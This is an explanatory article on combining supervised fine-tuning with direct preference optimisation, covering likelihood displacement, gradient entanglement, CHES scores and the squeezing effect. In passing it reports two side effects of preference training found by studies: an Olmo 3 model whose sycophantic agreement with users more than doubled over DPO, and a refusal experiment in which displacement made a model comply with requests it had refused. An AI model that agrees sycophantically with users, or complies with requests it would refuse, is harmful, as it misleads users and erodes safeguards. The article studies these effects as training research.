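# Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in language models: how the two terms interact and when each helps

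## The two losses and the ways of combining them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation both train a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. SFT teaches it to do so by imitation, training it to make good example responses to prompts more probable. In preference optimisation, annotators or another model compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then shifts the model towards that response and away from the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the target in preference optimisation is a ranking, rather than a particular answer as in SFT.

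Developers of open models commonly use both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation. They can run the two one after the other, alternate between them, or add them together as terms of a single loss, the quantity that training minimises. The choice matters because SFT acts on the probability of one response, whereas preference optimisation usually acts on the gap between the probabilities of two.

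### The probability of a response and the SFT loss

A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

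Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that, and $\theta$ the parameters that training adjusts. For each prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is a probability distribution over all possible responses. Researchers call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

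The SFT loss is the log-probability of the given response with its sign reversed (the negative log-likelihood), averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1, so its SFT loss is about 2.3. The loss would be zero only if the model gave this response with certainty. Raising the response's probability lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the loss does not depend on which of them are nearly as good and which are bad mistakes.

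### From preference pairs to DPO

A preference pair supplies some of that missing information. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts by turning the comparisons into a numerical score, or reward, for every response. The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as

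$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The annotator is equally likely to pick either response when their rewards are equal, and picks the higher-reward one about 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. Developers fit a reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

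In the next stage of RLHF the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score. A penalty holds the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model from which training began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from that data can get high scores for poor text.

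Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to reach the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from a known result, that the best policy for this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The normalising factor $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

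$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses of a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of the two rewards, and in that difference the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

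Here $\rho(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy. A training step now needs only four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of two fixed responses under two models. This simplicity explains much of why DPO is so widely used. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call it the de facto standard for alignment on a fixed set of preferences. They also write the loss in terms of margins, which makes it easier to read. A margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the square bracket is the policy's margin minus the reference model's.

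### One pair in numbers

In this example, a question has two answers, a correct one (chosen) and an incorrect one (rejected), and beta is 0.1. The table gives invented log-probabilities for both answers under the reference model and under two models that training could produce.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Margin minus reference margin | SFT loss on chosen | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
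| Reference model | −12 | −11 | −1 | 0 | 12 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −11 | −13 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0.554 |
| Policy B | −16 | −18 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 0.554 |

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the DPO loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693, for every pair. In policy A, the chosen response has become more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the bracket is 3. Multiplying by a beta of 0.1 gives 0.3. $\sigma(0.3)$ is 0.574, so the loss is 0.554.

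Both log-probabilities are 5 lower under policy B than under policy A. The subtraction removes this common change, so the DPO loss is again 0.554. But policy B gives the chosen response about 148 times less probability than policy A does, and about 55 times less than the reference model did before preference training. The SFT loss rises from 11 to 16. The DPO loss can thus improve while chosen responses become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Other methods share this invariance. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) notes that most methods of learning from pairs minimise some function of the difference between two scores.

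Probabilities over all responses must sum to one, so any probability the pair loses goes to other responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, where *a* is good, *b* is mediocre and *c* is worthless. The data contain a single comparison, in which *a* beats *b*, and the reference model gives *a* and *b* 0.45 each and *c* 0.1. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever *b* has probability zero and *a* has any positive probability, so a policy that gives *a* and *c* 0.5 each minimises it.

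### What beta and the reference model do

Beta multiplies the bracket in the DPO loss. With beta at 1, policy A's loss would be about 0.05, leaving little to gain from that pair. With beta at 0.1, the policy's margin would have to exceed the reference margin by 30 instead of 3 to bring the loss that low. A small beta therefore leaves an incentive to keep moving away from the reference model. A large beta makes the loss steeper at the start of training and makes it flatten out sooner, which is why beta can be described both as the strength of the preference signal and as the strength of the pull to the reference model.

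Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much beta matters for two models of 7 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and tested on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. Their Mistral model scored 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 with beta at 0.1, 16.25 at 0.01 and 12.36 at 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. The common default of 0.1 was therefore too high for both models, but results got worse not far below the best value.

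DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so the loss on a pair can fall while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the reference margin is −3, the policy margin is −1 and beta is 1. The policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, but because its margin is 2 higher than the reference's, the weight on this pair's update has already dropped from 0.5 at the start to 0.119. Negative reference margins are common, and occurred in about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs even with a reference model that had itself gone through preference training. In Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model at beta 0.1, the improvement over the reference was larger for the better response in 71.8% of validation pairs, but the policy gave that response the higher probability in only 49.5%.

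Published formulas for the DPO loss are not always accurate. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, prints the loss without the reference terms, which makes it a different loss unless the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

### The arrangements and the data they need

SFT usually comes first, and DPO then uses the finished SFT model as both its starting point and its frozen reference. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes this order as common practice, meant to keep training stable and improve overall performance. Even a recipe that appears to skip SFT may include some, because when no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses to obtain a reference model. Recent pipelines often add a third stage after DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models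 from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using reinforcement learning at this stage, on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Running SFT and preference optimisation in sequence takes two datasets. The SFT demonstrations must be worth copying, but a preference pair needs only a useful contrast, even if both responses are mediocre. Preference annotations can also be cheaper. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce data for school mathematics, paying $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference annotation.

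Olmo 3's reasoning models show how far the two requirements can diverge. After SFT on about 2.3 million examples, further SFT on responses from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The developers then built preference pairs with Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen ones and responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 67.8 to 75.1, but its score on the mathematics test MATH fell from 94.4 to 92.4.

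The contrast between preferred and rejected responses can also train a model in behaviour that the dataset's makers did not intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled over the DPO stage.

Preference pairs should also resemble what the model itself would write. In the original DPO recipe, the SFT model generates both responses, and annotators then compare them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a way to stay close to this at scale. Meta ran six rounds of SFT followed by DPO, and for DPO it mainly used the newest preference data, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. Meta also used preferences to choose SFT data. For many prompts, the latest model generated 10 to 30 responses, and Meta used a reward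 model trained on human comparisons to select the one to train on.

Llama 3 also illustrates a second arrangement, DPO plus an SFT term. The developer adds the SFT loss on each pair's chosen response, multiplied by a weight, lambda, to the pair's DPO loss. Meta set lambda to 0.2. Models that handle images are also trained this way, for example in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026). The method needs no data beyond the preference pairs, but the chosen responses must be worth copying as well as better than the rejected ones. Olmo 3's chosen responses might well not be worth copying, given what further imitation of Qwen3 32B did to the model. The SFT term does not replace an SFT stage, and Meta used both.

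A third arrangement keeps demonstrations and preference pairs in separate datasets, possibly on unrelated prompts, and trains on both. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to do this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. A developer can minimise a weighted sum of the two losses at every step, which takes considerably more memory. The developer can instead use a weighted coin flip at each step to choose between a demonstration and a preference pair, which on average optimises the same weighted sum. Or the developer can finish one dataset before starting the other, in either order. Someone who fine-tunes a released chat model on their own data is doing DPO before SFT. With separate datasets, the chosen responses do not have to double as demonstrations, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give each dataset.

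### Two questions to keep apart

With any of these arrangements, researchers compute log-probabilities on a fixed set of pairs to see whether the chosen responses stay likely. They also need to know whether the model's answers get better, which requires having the model write answers and then checking the solutions or asking people or another model to compare them.

A model's performance and the probability it gives to good responses can move in opposite directions. In the experiments of Liu, Liu and Cohan, DPO generally lowered token probabilities, while the Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score more than doubled at the best setting. They averaged over the whole vocabulary, so they did not measure the chosen responses directly. In Olmo 3, training designed to make good responses more likely left the model worse.

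Any response in a dataset is one of an enormous number that the model could give. If its probability falls, the lost probability may go to an equally good paraphrase, in which case readers of the model's answers won't notice, or to something like response *c*, which no annotator compared with any other response.

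## Why preference training can make preferred responses less likely

The DPO loss permits likelihood displacement, as policy B in the earlier example shows. Training need not produce it, because policy A makes the chosen response more likely and fits the pair just as well. Whether a model ends up like A or B depends on the training steps, each of which follows the gradient of the loss.

### One training step on one pair

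The gradient of a log-probability is a vector with one entry for each parameter of the model. It points in the direction that raises the log-probability fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Let $g_+$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_-$ that of the rejected response's. Differentiating the DPO loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -w\,(g_+ - g_-), \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

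The weight $w$ starts at half of beta and shrinks towards zero as the policy's margin grows past the reference model's. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta w\,(g_+ - g_-)$. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta w\,\big(\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle\big)$$

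$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta w\,\big(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_-\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. So the chosen response becomes less likely when

$$\langle g_+, g_-\rangle > \|g_+\|^2$$

Suppose $g_+$ has length 2, $g_-$ has length 3 and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 4.8, which exceeds 4, the squared length of $g_+$, so the chosen log-probability falls. In units of $\eta w$, it falls by 0.8 and the rejected one falls by 4.2, so the margin grows by 3.4. The margin can never shrink in such a step, because its change is $\eta w\,\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$.

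Dividing the condition by the lengths of both gradients turns it into a comparison between their cosine and the ratio $\|g_+\|/\|g_-\|$. A cosine is at most 1, so the chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. If the chosen response has the longer gradient, both responses can become more likely. The weight $w$ multiplies both changes, so on a single pair beta and the reference model affect the size of the step but not its direction. Over a whole dataset, they also affect which pairs dominate the update.

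Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived this condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They used the term "gradient entanglement" to describe how the change in each response's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on pairs of summaries and tracked the log-probabilities of both responses in held-out pairs. In both models, the two log-probabilities rose and fell together. Towards the end of training, both were rising in Mistral and falling in Llama-3.

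They also observed that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, partly because of how a model computes probabilities. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Raising a token's logit raises its log-probability at a rate of one minus its probability, so the rate is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. A response that already has a high probability, for instance because SFT has just trained the model on it, therefore tends to have a short gradient.

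### Responses that share most of their words

Two answers to the same question often share words, so their gradients point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of responses that differ only in one token in the middle. The gradients from the two responses cancel on the tokens before it. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response's version of the differing token, but lowers the probability the model gives to the shared tokens that follow it in the chosen response.

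Surprisingly, later tokens in the chosen answer can become less likely, as a small invented example shows. The chosen answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected answer is "Negative sentiment". The token "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", with only one other token possible in each case. DPO pushes "sentiment" up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one. The downward push is stronger because the gradient is larger where the probability is lower. If the two contexts are so similar that a push in one carries over fully to the other, the log-probability of "sentiment" in the chosen answer falls by 0.02 (in units of $\eta w$).

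The whole answer becomes less likely if the shared tokens lose more than the differing word gains. By the same arithmetic, the differing word's gain is $1 - p(\text{Positive}) + p(\text{Negative})$. If both words start at 0.5, the gain is 1, and fifty shared tokens like the one above would cancel it. If SFT has already brought "Positive" to 0.99 and "Negative" to 0.01, the gain is only 0.02. One shared token then cancels it, and a second makes the chosen answer less likely overall.

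The theorem assumes that shared tokens are more probable after the chosen word and that updates to these tokens in one response carry over fully to the other. To test its predictions, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, to label the sentiment of tweets, then ran DPO with the wrong label as the rejected answer. The log-probability of the chosen answer rose when the answer was only "Positive" or "Negative". It fell when the word "sentiment" followed the label, and fell further when the shared ending was longer. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities was negative for single-word answers and increased with the length of the shared ending.

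The direction of these results fits the theory, but the inequality did not correctly predict the runs with shared endings. In those runs, the chosen log-probability fell even though the measured gradients did not satisfy the condition for a fall. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the small-step approximation is too loose. The condition is therefore a better guide to what makes a fall more likely than to when one will occur.

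### Likelihood displacement with a single token

Shared words can't be the only cause, because the chosen response can also lose probability when each response is one token long. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed this in the paper that introduced the term likelihood displacement. By their definition it has occurred when training has lowered the preference loss and the average log-probability of chosen responses is also lower:

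$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses that mean the opposite.

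In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens for one pass over the data, then ran DPO on a single prompt chosen at random. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
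|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

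The variants are mostly the same word in lower case or with a space before it, which the vocabulary treats as separate tokens. The displacement was benign when the two training tokens had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were close, probability often went to a token that meant the opposite. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, conflicts between many training examples or the SFT stage. Using a single prompt with one-token answers rules out most of these causes, and Razin and colleagues saw the same behaviour without the SFT stage.

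Their explanation concerns the last step of the computation. The network turns the prompt into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. A DPO step on a single-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the logit of every token $z$ changes in proportion to the alignment of $W_z$ with that direction, $\langle W_z,\, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$.

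The theorem of Razin and colleagues states that the chosen token's log-probability is pushed down harder the larger this sum is:

$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle + \sum_{z \ne y_w, y_l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the two training tokens have similar unembeddings. The rest is large when the unembeddings of other probable tokens align with the difference between those two unembeddings.

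Two-dimensional vectors can reproduce the "No" and "Never" result. Let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1), which points away from negation. Adding this difference to $h$ changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −4 and +2. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. If the three probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the log-probability of "No" initially falls at a rate of 0.3 while that of "Yes" rises at a rate of 3.7. The one-step condition also predicts that "No" becomes less likely, because the inner product of the gradients (0.425) exceeds the squared length of $g_+$ (0.125).

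Yuan and colleagues prove the opposite for single-token answers: the chosen token must become more likely. The two theorems rest on different assumptions about what training changes. Yuan and colleagues freeze the hidden embeddings $h$ and train only the unembeddings. A step then raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves all others unchanged, so the logit for "Yes" cannot rise. Razin and colleagues let both change, and treat each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can move independently of the others. Real training also moves the hidden embeddings, but not independently, because every prompt passes through the same network. The chosen label did become more likely in GPT-2's single-word run, so displacement is not inevitable in this setting.

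### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}},\; \sum_{k'} h_{x,\,y_l^{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y^{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding the model computes from the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of a response. The score is the inner product of the summed hidden embeddings for the chosen and rejected responses, minus the squared norm of the chosen sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. The formula has the same form as the one-step condition, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients.

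The score replaces a set of coefficients in the theorem with 1. These coefficients depend on the model's predictions and can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The paper justifies the replacement by showing that they were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training, so a developer can rank pairs before running DPO.

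The main test used five subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs each, centred on the lowest, 25th, 50th, 75th and highest percentiles of CHES score across the dataset, with a separate DPO run on each subset. For all three models, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen responses became much less likely after training on high-scoring subsets and more likely after training on low-scoring ones. The result also held on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

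Two simpler measures failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes that turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause of displacement. The other was the inner product of the final hidden embeddings alone. In almost every subset selected using either measure, the chosen responses became more likely.

However, the score partly measures length. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings from UltraFeedback responses were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, and the test does not show how much of the ranking comes from length. A length-normalised version was used to filter data for a refusal experiment, in which displacement had led a model to comply with many requests it had previously refused.

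### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) set out to explain why every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses. Because total probability is fixed, other responses must have become more likely.

The proposed explanation is based on how the softmax behaves when training pushes a token down. That token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gets the biggest boost. In the invented example below, a model chooses between four tokens, and each column shows the probabilities after one step of the same size.

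| Token | Before | Push "grey" down | Push "red" down | Push "grey" down and "blue" up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| blue | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| green | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| grey | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Pushing down "grey", which was already unlikely, frees less than 0.01 of probability. But "red" gains 0.10, mostly from "blue" and "green", which were not pushed down. This is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most probable of the other tokens always gains, and argue that the rest lose more when the distribution is more peaked and when the pushed-down token is less likely. Pushing down "red", the most probable token, does not have this effect.

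In DPO, the rejected response is often unlikely from the outset, especially when another model or a person wrote it. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. To find where the lost probability went, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position along the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of the chosen response had risen during SFT, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens may not form a good answer together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that their growing probability helps explain why models fall into repeating phrases. Longer SFT before DPO made the probability of the other responses fall faster. This fits the theory, because SFT on chosen responses makes the distribution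 more peaked and leaves rejected responses less likely.

If unlikely rejected responses cause the damage, making them likelier before DPO should reduce it. To test this, they ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, then ran DPO as usual. The likelihood of other responses fell more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained with ordinary SFT, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

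The proof covers only the downward push, with the hidden features held fixed. This limit matters because, as the last column of the table shows, pushing the chosen token up in the same context cancels the side effects on the other logits, and "blue" rises to 0.41. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and leave the interplay of the two pushes to later work. Their account therefore applies mainly after the two responses diverge, when the model is predicting in different contexts. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images, attributes the effect more narrowly to pairs where the rejected response is an easy negative, one that the model already separates well. The weight $w$ should suppress the push from such pairs, but it often leaves too much of it in place.

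### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages of DPO training: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation in which DPO does little except suppress them, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset. They argue from the slope of the loss with respect to each probability, which is $-w/\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ for the chosen response and $w/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the rejected one. With beta below 1, as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its slope grows without limit and the slope for the chosen response vanishes.

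This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these slopes are taken with respect to the probabilities, while training updates the parameters. The less likely a response is, the less a change in the parameters moves its probability, and this exactly offsets the division by $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. In the gradient with respect to the parameters, $g_+$ and $g_-$ have the same weight $w$, which goes to zero as the margin grows. The remaining imbalance is in the lengths of $g_+$ and $g_-$. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also argues that the rejected response can dominate, because the same drop in probability changes the logarithm more when the response is unlikely.

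Yan and colleagues observed the predicted course in a toy model, a small network trained on 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never occurred in the pairs. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while the two unseen responses became more likely. The effect was mild when chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, and stronger when one or both started at 0.02. They argue, but do not derive, that once the upward push fades, the chosen response becomes less likely along with the rejected one because the two share tokens.

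A further experiment varied the source of the pairs for two Baichuan2 models on mathematics, with GPT-4 grading the solutions. Before DPO, 32.2% of the 13-billion-parameter model's solutions got full marks. This rose to 37.1% after training on the model's own responses and fell to 26.8% when both responses came from elsewhere. The 33-billion-parameter model improved in both cases, from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own responses and to 46.6% with outside ones. The outside pairs combined reference solutions with the output of a weaker model, so they differed from the model's own pairs in quality and style as well as in likelihood.

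### Where the explanations conflict

In all of these accounts, the preferred response becomes less likely because training pushes down the probability of the rejected one. SFT has no such push, and the responses in its training set rarely become less likely. The accounts differ on where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues expect it to scatter at random over unseen responses. In the squeezing account, it goes to whatever the model already favoured, and in the theory of Razin and colleagues, it goes to tokens that align with the difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

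The OLMo-1B run distinguishes between the last two explanations. "No" started as the model's most likely response, with a probability of 0.85, so pushing down "Never" should have squeezed more probability into it. Instead, "No" fell to 0.01. Squeezing alone cannot produce that result, but movement of the hidden embedding can. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon and attributes it to errors growing fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. It is safer to use "displacement" for the observation and "squeezing" for one possible cause.

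The accounts also differ on which pairs are risky. If unlikely rejected responses cause the problem, on-policy data should help, and Ren and Sutherland recommend it, as do Yan and colleagues. If similarity between the preferred and rejected responses causes it, on-policy data can make it worse, since a model's own answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used the model's own responses, and displacement was severe. By contrast, a strong and a very weak outside model wrote Olmo 3's pairs, so the two responses are probably less alike, but the rejected ones may be unlikely under the model being trained.

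It is less clear how much squeezing matters in a well-tuned run. Ren and Sutherland made repeated passes over a small dataset, and they describe the problem as one that arises when DPO runs for too long. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined which push had moved the model towards the answers it finally gave to held-out prompts in a DPO run tuned for stability. If squeezing mattered there, much of that movement would come from the push against rejected responses. The study found that most of it came from the push towards chosen responses, and detected no clear contribution from the push against rejected ones.

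## What the SFT term does to each update, and how its weight is set

If the push against the rejected response drags the chosen one down, an obvious remedy is to push the chosen response up harder. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss does this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

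Policies A and B in the first section had the same DPO loss, 0.554, although B made the chosen response much less likely. The combined loss is 0.554 + 11λ for A and 0.554 + 16λ for B, so A has the lower loss for any positive λ.

The gradient shows what happens in a single training step:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(w+\lambda)\,g_+ + w\,g_-$$

$g_+$ and $g_-$ are again the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The DPO weight $w$ starts at half beta and shrinks as the policy's margin grows beyond the reference model's. Training now pushes the chosen log-probability up with weight $w+\lambda$ and still pushes the rejected one down with weight $w$.

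### How large lambda has to be

A small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two log-probabilities by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big[(w+\lambda)\|g_+\|^2 - w\langle g_+, g_-\rangle\big]$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big[(w+\lambda)\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - w\|g_-\|^2\big]$$

The chosen response becomes more likely when the first line is positive, that is, when

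$$\lambda > w\left(\frac{\langle g_+, g_-\rangle}{\|g_+\|^2} - 1\right)$$

When lambda is zero, this reduces to the condition for plain DPO in the previous section. Suppose beta is 0.1, training has just begun, so $w$ is 0.05, and the inner product is 1.5 times the squared length of $g_+$. The threshold is then 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. The table shows the changes, in units of $\eta$, for one such case, where the chosen gradient has length 2, the rejected gradient has length 4, and the cosine between them is 0.75.

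| Lambda | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| 0.025 | 0 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 0.1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.2 | +0.70 | +0.70 | 0 |

The rejected response gains too, because its gradient overlaps with the chosen response's and nothing in the SFT term lowers its probability. In the last row the two responses gain equally, so the model has stopped learning the preference on this pair. A lambda larger than the one in that row would shrink the margin.

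This holds generally because the SFT term changes the margin by $\eta\lambda\,(\|g_+\|^2 - \langle g_+, g_-\rangle)$, which is negative exactly when plain DPO would make the chosen response less likely. So on the pairs that need the SFT term, it makes the chosen response more likely but narrows the margin. On all other pairs, it leaves the margin unchanged or widens it.

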